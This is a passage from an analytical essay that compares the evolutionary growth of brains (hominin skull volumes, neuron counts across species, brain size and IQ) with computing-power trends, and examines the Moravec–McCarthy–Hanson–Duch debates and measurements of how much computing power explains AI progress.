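Miller, Barton and Nunn reached a similar conclusion in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, without separating the two levels. They compared four models of how far hominin brains departed from the size expected for their bodies. The best-fitting model included both a steady direction and acceleration. It scored nearly six points better than the model with only a steady direction, but only about 1.5 points better than the model with only acceleration, which is too small a gap to mean much. The evidence for acceleration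 is therefore stronger than the evidence for a consistent trend.

The findings of Püschel and colleagues conflict with *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, which describes frequent stasis and argues that growth driven by processes within species should have been smoother. Part of the disagreement may arise because Püschel and colleagues studied brain size relative to body mass, whereas the review and Gingerich described volumes. If bodies become smaller, relative brain size can rise while brain volume stays level.

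Missing data are a weakness of the 2024 study. Of the 285 fossils with a brain volume, 184 had no body mass of their own, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range for the species, narrowed by period and region where they had enough fossils. Random draws tend to hide any connection between brain size and body mass within a species, and they found no such connection. But they got the same result when they filled the gaps another way, and the connection is also weak in large samples of living humans and other primates.

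These rates don't measure how strongly evolution favoured larger brains. González-Forero built a mathematical model in which hominin brains reach their observed sizes without any direct selection for brain size. Brains grow in the model because the genes that affect them also affect the late development of the ovaries, which selection favours. Anyone who treats the rate of brain growth as the speed of a search for intelligence is assuming that selection favoured larger brains.

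### From one generation to the next

Computing trends cover decades, and a human generation is about 25 years. A fair comparison might therefore use the change in brains over one or two generations. Nobody has measured this in fossils, but Gingerich estimated it by extrapolation.

He expressed rates in haldanes rather than darwins. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation, with the standard deviation measuring how much individuals in a population differ. Two older collections, totaling more than 2,500 human brains, gave a standard deviation of about 10% of the average, or 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. A million years contains 40,000 generations of 25 years each, so the long-term slope of 0.416 is only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation.

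Gingerich then calculated a rate for every pair of ages in the record, 4,747 in all, plotted the rates against the time between the ages, and fitted a line. The shortest interval was about 20 generations. Extending the line down to a single generation gave a step rate of 0.15 standard deviations. That is the same as the median of 814 step rates from field studies of living populations, so the hominin rate does not seem unusual.

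If brains kept growing at the step rate, they would double very quickly:

1. A step of 0.15 standard deviations, each worth 0.1 log units, is 0.015 log units per generation.
2. A doubling needs 0.693 log units, so it takes 0.693 / 0.015, or about 46 generations.
3. At 25 years each, 46 generations last about 1,150 years.

Dividing this by 18 months gives a ratio of about 770, but the same skulls also support a ratio of about a million.

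At this rate, brains would have doubled more than 2,700 times in 3.19 million years, but they doubled less than twice. Nearly all the steps must have cancelled one another out, leaving a net change of roughly 1/1,400 of their total.

Random steps partly cancel, so after n of them a population typically ends up about √n steps from where it started. The record covers 127,600 generations. The square root of that is 357, so a random walk with steps of 0.15 standard deviations would typically end about 54 standard deviations away. The fitted line rises by only 13 standard deviations. Something appears to have limited brain growth more than chance reversals would, and the usual explanation is stabilising selection, in which individuals far from the average leave fewer offspring. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so an increase in brain size that helps when food is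 plentiful can become a handicap when food is scarce.

But some of those steps may not have happened. The 233 skulls come from 98 ages, so each age has fewer than three skulls on average. Two skulls from the same population typically differ by about one standard deviation. If they are 20 generations apart, that difference looks like an evolutionary rate of 0.05 standard deviations per generation, even if the population has not changed.

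Averaging removes some of this noise and most of the apparent speed. When Gingerich grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years, the step rate fell from 0.15 to 0.009, or a doubling in about 19,000 years. When he also smoothed the averages, it fell to 0.003, or a doubling in about 55,000 years. Grouping removes real short-term fluctuations as well as errors, so the true step rate could be higher or lower than these figures.

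The step rate also varies much more between collections of skulls than the long-term slope does. In the five series mentioned above, Gingerich found steps from 0.026 to 0.286 standard deviations, which would double brain size in 6,700 and 600 years respectively. The median for all fourteen was 0.24, higher than the 0.15 from the combined series. The ratio of 770 is therefore better read as an illustration of how much the interval can change the result than as an estimate of how fast brains could have grown.

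### Why measured rates fall as the interval lengthens

Palaeontologists encountered this problem long before anyone applied it to hominin brains. They often measured rates in darwins, the change in a trait's natural logarithm per million years. Hanson's doubling time for the largest brains is equivalent to 0.020 darwins, less than half of Moravec's 0.046. The rate calculated from hominin skulls is 0.416 darwins, and the step rate of 0.15 standard deviations per generation is equivalent to 600. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows at 462,000 darwins.

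Darwins can be used to compare the growth of very different things, but the comparison can mislead in two ways. First, rates are higher for volumes than for lengths. A brain that doubles in volume without changing shape becomes only 26% longer, so its growth in darwins is three times as fast by volume as by length. Haldanes avoid this problem because the standard deviation of the logarithm of volume is also three times as large. Second, the rate depends on the interval over which it is measured, and this is true of haldanes too.

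In 1983, Gingerich compared rates of evolution measured over intervals of very different lengths and reported that the rate tended to be lower over longer intervals. How steeply it falls depends on the kind of change. If a trait changes steadily in one direction, ten times the interval brings ten times the change, so the rate stays constant. In a random walk, ten times the interval brings only about three times the change, so the rate falls to about a third. If a trait fluctuates around a fixed value, ten times the interval brings no more change, so the rate falls to a tenth.

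On a graph of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval, steady change in one direction gives a slope of 0, a random walk gives −0.5, and no lasting change gives −1. For the ungrouped hominin skulls, Gingerich found a slope of −0.71, between a random walk and no lasting change. At that slope, the measured rate falls about fivefold when the interval is ten times as long.

Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, listed causes that researchers had proposed for the decline in measured rates over longer intervals, including reversals of direction and the arithmetic of plotting a ratio against its own denominator. To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that two skulls differ by 0.1 log units because of measurement error alone, with no evolution between them. The calculated rate is 100 darwins if the skulls are 1,000 years apart, but 0.1 darwins if they are a million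 years apart.

A real acceleration of evolution could also contribute, because many of the shortest intervals are recent. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because rates over short intervals are also high among much older fossils.

A doubling time makes sense only when a trait keeps changing in the same direction. If the trait follows a random walk, the useful measure is how much variation each generation adds, and if it fluctuates around a fixed value, the useful measure is the size of the fluctuations. Neither can be divided by computing's doubling time to give a ratio of rates. The ratio is therefore meaningful only if brains grew steadily, which describes hominins fairly well over three million years but poorly over a thousand generations.

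Computing power has grown much more consistently in one direction. Doubling every 18 months for thirty years gives 20 doublings, and a forecaster who measures the rate over ten years or over thirty gets nearly the same answer. Brains seem slow beside computers partly because so much of their short-term change reversed. Moravec instead contrasted human foresight with "blind" evolution taking smaller and slower steps, but the step from one generation to the next may not have been particularly small.

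No one has measured brain growth and computing growth over the same interval. Fifty years of computing spans two human generations, which is too short for the fossil record, and computing is too recent to compare with a million years of brain growth. Moravec's ratio compares average brain growth over 500 million years with a computing trend over a few decades. Measuring brain growth over a shorter interval brings the two timescales closer, but it also replaces a fairly secure average with a less secure extrapolation.

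The right interval depends on the question. For the path from worms to humans, the relevant averages cover half a billion years, and Moravec's ratio of ten million is within a factor of about two and a half of the alternatives. For the last step, from apelike ancestors to humans, the ratio is closer to one million. The choice makes a large difference if a forecast converts geological time directly into calendar time. Hanson's doubling time would shorten Moravec's 2003 forecast from 35 years to about 15, and the hominin rate would lengthen it to more than 300, although there is no good reason to apply a rate from the last three million years to the 347 million before them.

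The ratios in the table all use an 18-month doubling time for computing power. They would be 50% larger with a doubling time of one year and 25% smaller with a doubling time of two years.

| What grew | Interval | Doubling time in years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative brain size of mammals | 45 million years | 45 million | 30 million |
| Largest brains, from body mass and relative brain size | 550 million years | 34 million | 23 million |
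| Number of neurons, flatworms to humans | 500 million years | 21.5 million | 14 million |
| Mass of the heaviest nervous systems | 500 million years | 15 million | 10 million |
| Hominin brain volume, earliest species to late Palaeolithic | 7 million years | 3.3 million | 2.2 million |
| Brain size in the human lineage | 4 million years | 2.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Hominin brain volume, fourteen studies combined | 3.19 million years | 1.67 million | 1.1 million |
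| Hominin brain volume, 1984 compilation | 2.49 million years | 1.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Hominin brain volume, if it grew only in phases II and IV | 1.2 million years | 620,000 | 410,000 |
| Hominin step rate, skulls grouped by 100,000 years | one generation, extrapolated | 19,000 | 13,000 |
| Hominin step rate, skulls not grouped | one generation, extrapolated | 1,150 | 770 |

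## Whether a larger brain means more intelligence

The doubling time of brain size can be used as a doubling time for intelligence only if intelligence grows with brain size. Comparing species by brain weight gives little support for this. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, and a sperm whale's, at 8 kilograms or more, is over five times as heavy.

Humans rank first in relative brain size, which biologists often measure with the encephalisation quotient. The human quotient is 7 to 8, against about 3 for whales and dolphins and 1.3 for the African elephant. Among other animals, the ranking matches intelligence less well. An elephant scores about the same as a walrus, a camel or a squirrel, and capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly.

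### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed that the number of neurons matters more than the size of the brain or the body. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested this on a brain larger than a human's by counting the cells in one male African elephant's brain. They used a method called the isotropic fractionator, in which researchers grind brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact, shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count them in small samples and multiply up to the full volume. An antibody that stains the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells are neurons.

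The elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The cerebral cortex, which mammals use for planning and reasoning, had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human figure of 16.3 billion.

Herculano-Houzel had proposed counting the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that measure the elephant scores far higher than humans. After counting the elephant's neurons, she and her colleagues kept only the cortex count as the measure linked to cognitive ability. The change is reasonable if the extra cerebellar neurons serve the trunk, as they suspect. But they chose the cortex after seeing which measure ranked humans first, so that ranking is weak evidence that the cortex is the right measure.

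In the last column of the table, the raven's figure is for the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. The whole-brain figures for the apes are estimates, not full counts.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | no count | 37.2 billion (disputed) |
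| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (12.8 billion in an older count) |
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Humans could rank first only in the last column, and only if the pilot whale's figure is wrong. The human average is uncertain too. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies of the human cortex found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had about twice as many neurons as others. The lowest individual count was 7.2 billion, below the estimate for a gorilla.

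### Why volume is a poor guide to neurons

Neurons differ in size, so equal amounts of brain tissue can contain very different numbers of them. A milligram of cortical grey matter contains up to 122,000 neurons in a mouse, about 21,000 in a human and under 4,000 in an elephant.

The difference follows a pattern. If M is the mass of the cortex and N its number of neurons, then across species

M = c · N^a

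where c is a constant. In Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, the exponent a is about 1.58 for mammals other than primates and 1.09 for primates. Outside the primates, then, a cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 38 times as heavy, because the neurons themselves become larger. In primates it is only about 12 times as heavy. For a cortex as heavy as the minke whale's, the primate rule gives 36 billion neurons and the rule for other mammals gives 3.4 billion.

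These rules have exceptions. A raccoon has about twice as many cortical neurons as its cortical mass would suggest, and a brown bear has only a quarter as many. For a brain of human mass, the primate rule gives 24.5 billion cortical neurons, 50% more than the average human count.

Fossil skulls preserve only brain volume, but using volume instead of neuron count distorts growth rates less than comparisons between species. The exponent relating whole-brain size to neuron count is 1.13 in primates, so the hominin doubling time of 1.67 million years for volume becomes about 1.9 million for neurons. The exponent for other mammals is 1.29, which would lengthen Moravec's doubling time from 15 million years to 19 million if it held for all animals since the Cambrian. Choosing a different interval changes the doubling time much more than either correction does. Treating a whale, a dinosaur and an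 ape as successive points on one scale of ability is a larger error than using volume.

### The pilot whale

The highest cortical neuron count for any mammal comes from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014), a study of ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. Mortensen and colleagues counted cells in small, randomly placed frames within thin slices of tissue, a method called stereology, and found a density of about 31 million neurons per cubic centimetre. Multiplying this by the average cortical volume of 1,209 cubic centimetres gives about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice the human number by the same method. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why humans are cognitively superior to whales.

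Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted only about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale, by applying the rule they had found in cloven-hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives. No one has yet tested that prediction on a pilot whale with the isotropic fractionator, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, used this method on a minke whale. They divided the cortex of one hemisphere into 148 blocks, processed each separately and doubled the total to get 3.2 billion neurons. An earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion for the same species.

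They blamed the gap on undersampling. The earlier researchers had examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in frames that probably averaged less than one neuron each. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 198 per pilot whale. Density also varies nearly fourfold across the minke whale's cortex, so a few frames could easily miss the variation.

But undersampling should produce estimates that are too low as often as too high. The estimates for the ten pilot whales were all between 29 and 46 billion neurons, with none near 3 billion, so if the low figure is right, the older method must also be biased. The newer method could be biased too, if its antibody fails to stain some whale neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that the two methods roughly agree on the number of other cells in the minke whale, but this is a weak check. If the antibody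 had missed 9.6 billion neurons, they would have been counted among the 133 billion other cells, raising that total by less than a tenth.

The low count is better supported, because the group predicted it in advance and it fits the pattern in other mammals. But it comes from a single animal, and the laboratory was testing its own hypothesis with its own method. If a similar count of a pilot whale came near 37 billion, humans would not rank first on any measure in the table.

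### Birds, wiring and the limits of counting

Among closely related species, larger brains go with better performance on cognitive tasks. Across primates, absolute brain size predicts success on these tasks much better than the encephalisation quotient does, according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*. This is expected if neurons matter, since larger primate brains contain more of them.

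Brain size is less closely related to intelligence when distantly related groups are compared. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Can Kabadayi and colleagues tested birds with food inside a transparent cylinder. The animal has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for the food. Ravens succeeded every time, as chimpanzees had, though a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large. Jackdaws did better than bonobos and gorillas, whose brains are 70 to 94 times as large.

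Neuron density explains part of this. The brains of songbirds and parrots contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, according to *Bird brains*, a commentary on avian cognition. Yet a chimpanzee has about five times as many cortical neurons as a raven has in its pallium. The tie may also exaggerate the similarity, since a test on which both species score 100% cannot show which is more capable.

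Even the number of neurons in the pallium can be a misleading measure of intelligence. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, compared members of the crow family with chickens, pigeons and ostriches. Crows and ostriches had similar numbers of pallial neurons, but crows had about twice as many in the associative areas, which combine information from different senses and help to plan actions. The location and connections of neurons therefore matter as well as their number.

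The same number of neurons may also do different amounts of work. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and fewer sites for receiving signals than neurons of the giraffe, a distant relative with a much smaller brain. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) notes that neuron numbers rise with body mass in both birds and mammals, so a high count need not mean exceptional intelligence. It also cites small-brained fishes that match larger-brained animals, including primates, on some cognitive tasks.

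Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, observed that bees navigate, communicate and build nests with about a million neurons, and concluded that programming seems to matter no less than capacity. They also cited elephants, which have more neurons than humans, but this example is less persuasive because nearly all of the elephant's extra neurons are in the cerebellum.

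### Brain volume and test scores

Comparing people with one another avoids the differences between species. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 people. Most reasonable ways of analysing the data gave a correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, registered their analysis in advance and applied it to 13,608 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found a correlation of 0.19 after allowing for height, social background and ancestry.

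A correlation of 0.25 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, since 0.25² = 0.0625. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose brain is about 10% larger than average (one standard deviation) would score 3.75 points higher on average. But scores among people with identical brain volumes would still vary almost as much as in the whole population, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points instead of 15.

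The correlation could arise because something else, such as childhood nutrition, affects both brain size and test scores. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they share a home and parents. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) found in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. A small causal effect of size is therefore plausible, though siblings differ in genes that might affect size and wiring separately. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, but men and women have about the same average scores on broad intelligence tests, so a difference in brain volume between groups does not necessarily lead to a difference in ability.

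The modern correlation between brain size and IQ can't explain the step from ape to human. Hominin brains grew by about 13 of today's standard deviations in 3.2 million years. At 3.75 IQ points per standard deviation, that would add 49 points, which few people would accept as the whole difference between an australopithecine and a modern human. IQ has no meaning across such a distance, and extra brain size may have added more intelligence when brains were smaller, so we can infer little from the modern correlation about what the earlier growth achieved.

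### Modern brains without civilisation

Human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed, wrote or built factories. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* that *Homo sapiens* fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, already had brain volumes within today's range. Farming began about 11,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago and industrialisation about 250 years ago, so more than 95% of the time since the Jebel Irhoud people lived had passed before farming began.

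The average brain did grow during that time. Gingerich's trend line gives about 1,250 cubic centimetres for 300,000 years ago and 1,412 today, an increase of 13%, or less than a fifth of a doubling.

One possible explanation is that the brain changed in ways that volume does not capture. Neubauer and colleagues found that it became rounder and reached its modern shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. That might reflect new wiring, but farming began more than 20,000 years later. People then took up farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. Their ancestors had separated long before, so the necessary mental capacity was probably already widespread, and people had probably lacked something else, such as the warmer and steadier climate that followed the last ice age.

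In *Do Birds Do It Much Better?*, the economic historian Brad DeLong draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and attributes most of humanity's later achievements to culture. A crow can bend a wire into a hook, but its daughter may have to discover this again. Humans teach one another, so each generation can start from what the last one knew. Language makes teaching easier, and a larger, better-connected population produces more inventions and loses fewer. DeLong suggests that individual humans may be only slightly more intelligent than chimpanzees or elephants, and that hands, speech and sociability account for most of the remaining difference.

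Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania, where people seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. He argued that a small population cannot maintain complex skills, because few learners equal the best teacher. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, replied that his model works only under implausible conditions and conflicts with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Their criticism of population size as the explanation does not affect the more basic point that farming, writing and industry depended on accumulated knowledge.

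The usual reply is that human culture could not have developed with a smaller brain. Learning a language or copying a long sequence of actions takes memory and attention, and no living animal with an ape-sized brain has built up a comparable culture. DeLong himself calls the size and density of the human neocortex "necessary but far from sufficient".

How large the brain had to be is much less clear. At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, about 750,000 years ago, people controlled fire, made several kinds of stone tool, hunted large animals and processed many plants. Gingerich's line gives an average brain of about 1,030 cubic centimetres for that date, under three quarters of today's. If Henrich is right that these skills took generations to accumulate, this kind of culture did not require a brain of modern size. It may even have driven later brain growth by making good learning more useful.

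### Small-brained hominins

Two extinct species provide a more direct test of the reply. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of about 426 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's. Its bones are between 100,000 and 60,000 years old, and archaeologists attribute to it stone tools from the same cave that are 190,000 to 50,000 years old. The rule in Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues gives nearly 8 billion cortical neurons for a primate brain of this size, half the human average. That may be too many, since the rule overestimates the human count.

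The stone tools are fairly secure evidence of what *Homo floresiensis* could do. The evidence is weaker for its discoverers' suggestion that it used fire and hunted *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of the elephant. Later work on the cave's sediments dated the clear signs of fire to about 41,000 years ago, after the last trace of the species, so modern humans are more likely to have made the fires. Cut marks on *Stegodon* bones show that the animals were butchered, but they might already have been dead when found.

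*Homo naledi*, from the Rising Star cave system in South Africa, had a brain of about 465 to 610 cubic centimetres and lived between 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, about the same time as the people of Jebel Irhoud. In 2023 its discoverer, Lee Berger, and his colleagues claimed that it buried its dead, engraved the cave walls and used fire for light. Martinón-Torres and colleagues, in *No scientific evidence that Homo naledi buried their dead and produced rock art*, objected that natural processes could explain the supposed graves and that nobody had shown who made the engravings or when. Archaeologists have also not securely tied stone tools to the species.

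If Berger is right, behaviour that many researchers associate with large brains needed a brain of only about 500 cubic centimetres. Otherwise, *Homo naledi* shows only that a small-brained hominin could survive in Africa alongside larger-brained ones. Casts of the inside of its skull have some humanlike features in the frontal region, which would fit the view that a brain's organisation can change without much growth, but a cast records only the brain's surface.

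Toolmaking, then, did not require a brain much larger than an ape's. Farming, writing and science may have, since only a large-brained species developed them, but we cannot tell from one species how large a brain they require. The evidence best supports treating brain size as one of several conditions that make intelligence possible, along with dense neurons, suitable wiring and accumulated culture. If so, the hominin doubling time of 1.67 million years measures only how quickly brain size grew, and intelligence itself could have grown faster or slower.

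## Whether computing power produces intelligence or only permits it

As with brain size, the question is whether computing power produces intelligence or only permits it. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, written in May 1976, seventeen days after the date on Moravec's essay, McCarthy argued that computing power was not sufficient for intelligence and that more of it was not necessary. Both claims were judgements, because nobody had a machine a billion times as powerful to test, or a program that made existing machines intelligent.

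On vision he had a more definite argument. Moravec had written that programmers already knew brute-force solutions to most problems in AI and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this false and turned Moravec's own figures against it:

1. The human visual system performs 10,000 whole-image operations a second on ten images a second, which is 1,000 operations per image.
2. A PDP-10 takes 160 seconds over each operation, so it needs 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one image.
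3. The KL-10, a newer model, would need 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours.

Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If he lacked only speed, he should have been able to show a computer fully interpreting one picture overnight. He had not done so, which suggests that programmers did not yet know what to compute.

A slow machine is still a serious handicap, though, to someone looking for the right program. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec described his work on a vehicle that steered by television camera. His program needed several minutes for each frame, and he often had to process tens of frames to see whether a change had helped, so a single test took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100. At a hundredfold, a five-hour test would take about three weeks, so he could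 not reasonably try such ideas. On this account, computing power is a pacing factor because it limits how many experiments a researcher can do in a year. McCarthy could accept that, since he had granted that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

Whether more computing power is needed may also depend on the task. In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec concedes that existing hardware could plausibly be enough for reasoning, but calls the same claim "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

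### The years at 1 MIPS

In 1998 Moravec offered the history of AI as evidence that computing power paces progress. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The machines became cheaper without becoming faster:

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
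| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so the field used better electronics to buy more machines of the same speed instead of faster ones. Researchers' opinions also influenced this choice. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that most of the field shared McCarthy's view that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Other researchers thought Moravec's estimate of a trillion operations a second was horribly pessimistic.

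From 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Robots began to drive across country, and in 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same search would have taken almost five years, which was possible in principle, but no laboratory would have attempted it on a hunch.

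Computer chess is Moravec's best comparison. Manufacturers lent chess programmers their largest machines for publicity, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI did not. But faster computers were not the only change in the 1990s. Sphinx II, the speech program Moravec cited, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. A faster computer made it practical to use those recordings but did not supply them.

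### Hanson's and Duch's objections

Hanson questioned whether Moravec's examples were representative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech because they expected to run short of computing power. They had chosen fields where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge, and they attributed slow progress there to the huge amount of knowledge that people would have to encode. If they were right, faster machines would not speed up progress in those fields.

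Moravec answered that researchers had made a mistake by drawing only on the conscious surface of thought. Most intuition is unconscious, he wrote, and requires trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec therefore accepted that hardware might not determine how fast machines acquire that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, though he agreed that larger systems would need much more data gathering. His paper had already suggested a partial answer. At 1 MIPS the best programs were hand-made, but at 100 MIPS programs that learned from examples did better, so more power let machines acquire knowledge that people would otherwise have to write down. Language models later did this on a vast scale, but they also needed enormous amounts of text.

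Hanson also asked whose computers mattered. If progress depended on the fastest machine available to any researcher, Moravec had to explain why the supercomputers of the 1980s had not helped. Moravec replied that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on one of them, the Connection Machine CM-2. Communication between its 4,096 processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, which two of the workstations on his desk could have matched. A count of operations per second can therefore overstate the power a programmer can use.

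If AI progress depended instead on the typical researcher's computer, funders could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving their machines to the rest. Moravec estimated that giving 1% of AI sites all the equipment would have put them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout might have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that progress should still speed up, because 1% of the researchers sharing 10% of the money would each have ten times as much, or 3.3 doublings of computing power.

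In reply, Moravec built the small model behind his remark about lottery tickets. In it, the price of computing halves every year. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and a 100-MIPS workstation with its support costs the same, so a thousand researchers, each with a workstation, cost $200 million a year. Moravec did not calculate the last two columns of the table, but they follow from his assumptions.

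| Researchers | Year each has 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | Researcher-years of work by then | Year if saved salaries also buy computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 19 | 9,500 | 18.4 |
| 125 | 17 | 2,125 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 14 | 140 | 12.4 |

Moravec's dates are later than his budget allows because he pooled only the money for computers. If the whole $200 million were pooled, n researchers could each have 2,000/n − 1 times the original computing power. Each of 500 researchers could have three times the original power, and each of ten could have 199 times. Moravec allowed them two times and 100 times.

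Even so, the ten would have to discover in 140 researcher-years what the thousand discovered in 20,000, so each would have to be about 143 times as productive. Hanson noted that the model does not specify how many trials the discoveries require, or how that number depends on the size of the workforce. If adding workers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec's model therefore depends on both machines and accumulated trial and error, and only the machines follow the hardware trend.

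The computer scientist Duch thought that speed was "just one necessary condition" and that a machine also needed the right structure. He mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project, which advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but produced little. He argued that chess needs only a simple structure, Go a more complex one, and everyday thinking a much more complex one than Go.

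Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse, whose brain is a thousandth the size of a human's, could achieve human intelligence. He estimated that the computers used in AI research had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain, so their failures should not have surprised anyone. This supports the claim that intelligence requires some minimum of computing power, which Duch had already granted, but it does not address Duch's point about structure. The elephant, whose brain is much heavier than a human's, is a better example for that point.

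### How much of the progress computing power explains

Participants in the 1998 debate had few measurements to draw on. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) later collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

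| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Growth in computing power per year | Data points | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 51% | 18 to 22 | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 5 | 87% |
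| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 33 | 85% |

Elo points rate players by their results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, which gives a program an expected score of 80% against its former self. A doubling is about three tenths of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds 73 points, for an expected score of 60%. Each further doubling adds about the same number of points. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produced only linear gains in performance, so the doubling time for computing power cannot be used as a doubling time for ability. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, the next ten years would add as many points as the last ten did.

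The evidence is uneven. Almost none of the about 200 papers on protein folding reported their computing power, so Thompson and colleagues had five data points, one of which they estimated from a different program. For BP, they removed a time trend because drilling becomes harder as companies exhaust the easy sites. They estimated that growing computing power added about 10 percentage points a year to BP's success rate, while harder drilling subtracted 14. These effects are difficult to separate because both are large and they run in opposite directions over the same years.

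Weather forecasting is a firmer case. The error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and the reason is well understood. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions multiplies the computation by eight. Before buying a faster machine, they can test the effect of more computing power directly by letting a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two and seeing whether the forecast improves. Thompson and colleagues cite these tests, and the large sums organisations paid for computers, to argue that more computing power causes better performance.

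Those tests show that more power helps, but not that it produced 88% of the progress in chess. R² measures how closely the data follow a line. If programmers improved their methods every year while computers became faster, the combined gain would appear as an effect of computing power. The measure of power in chess was positions examined per second, so faster code on the same machine also counted as more computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the share implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

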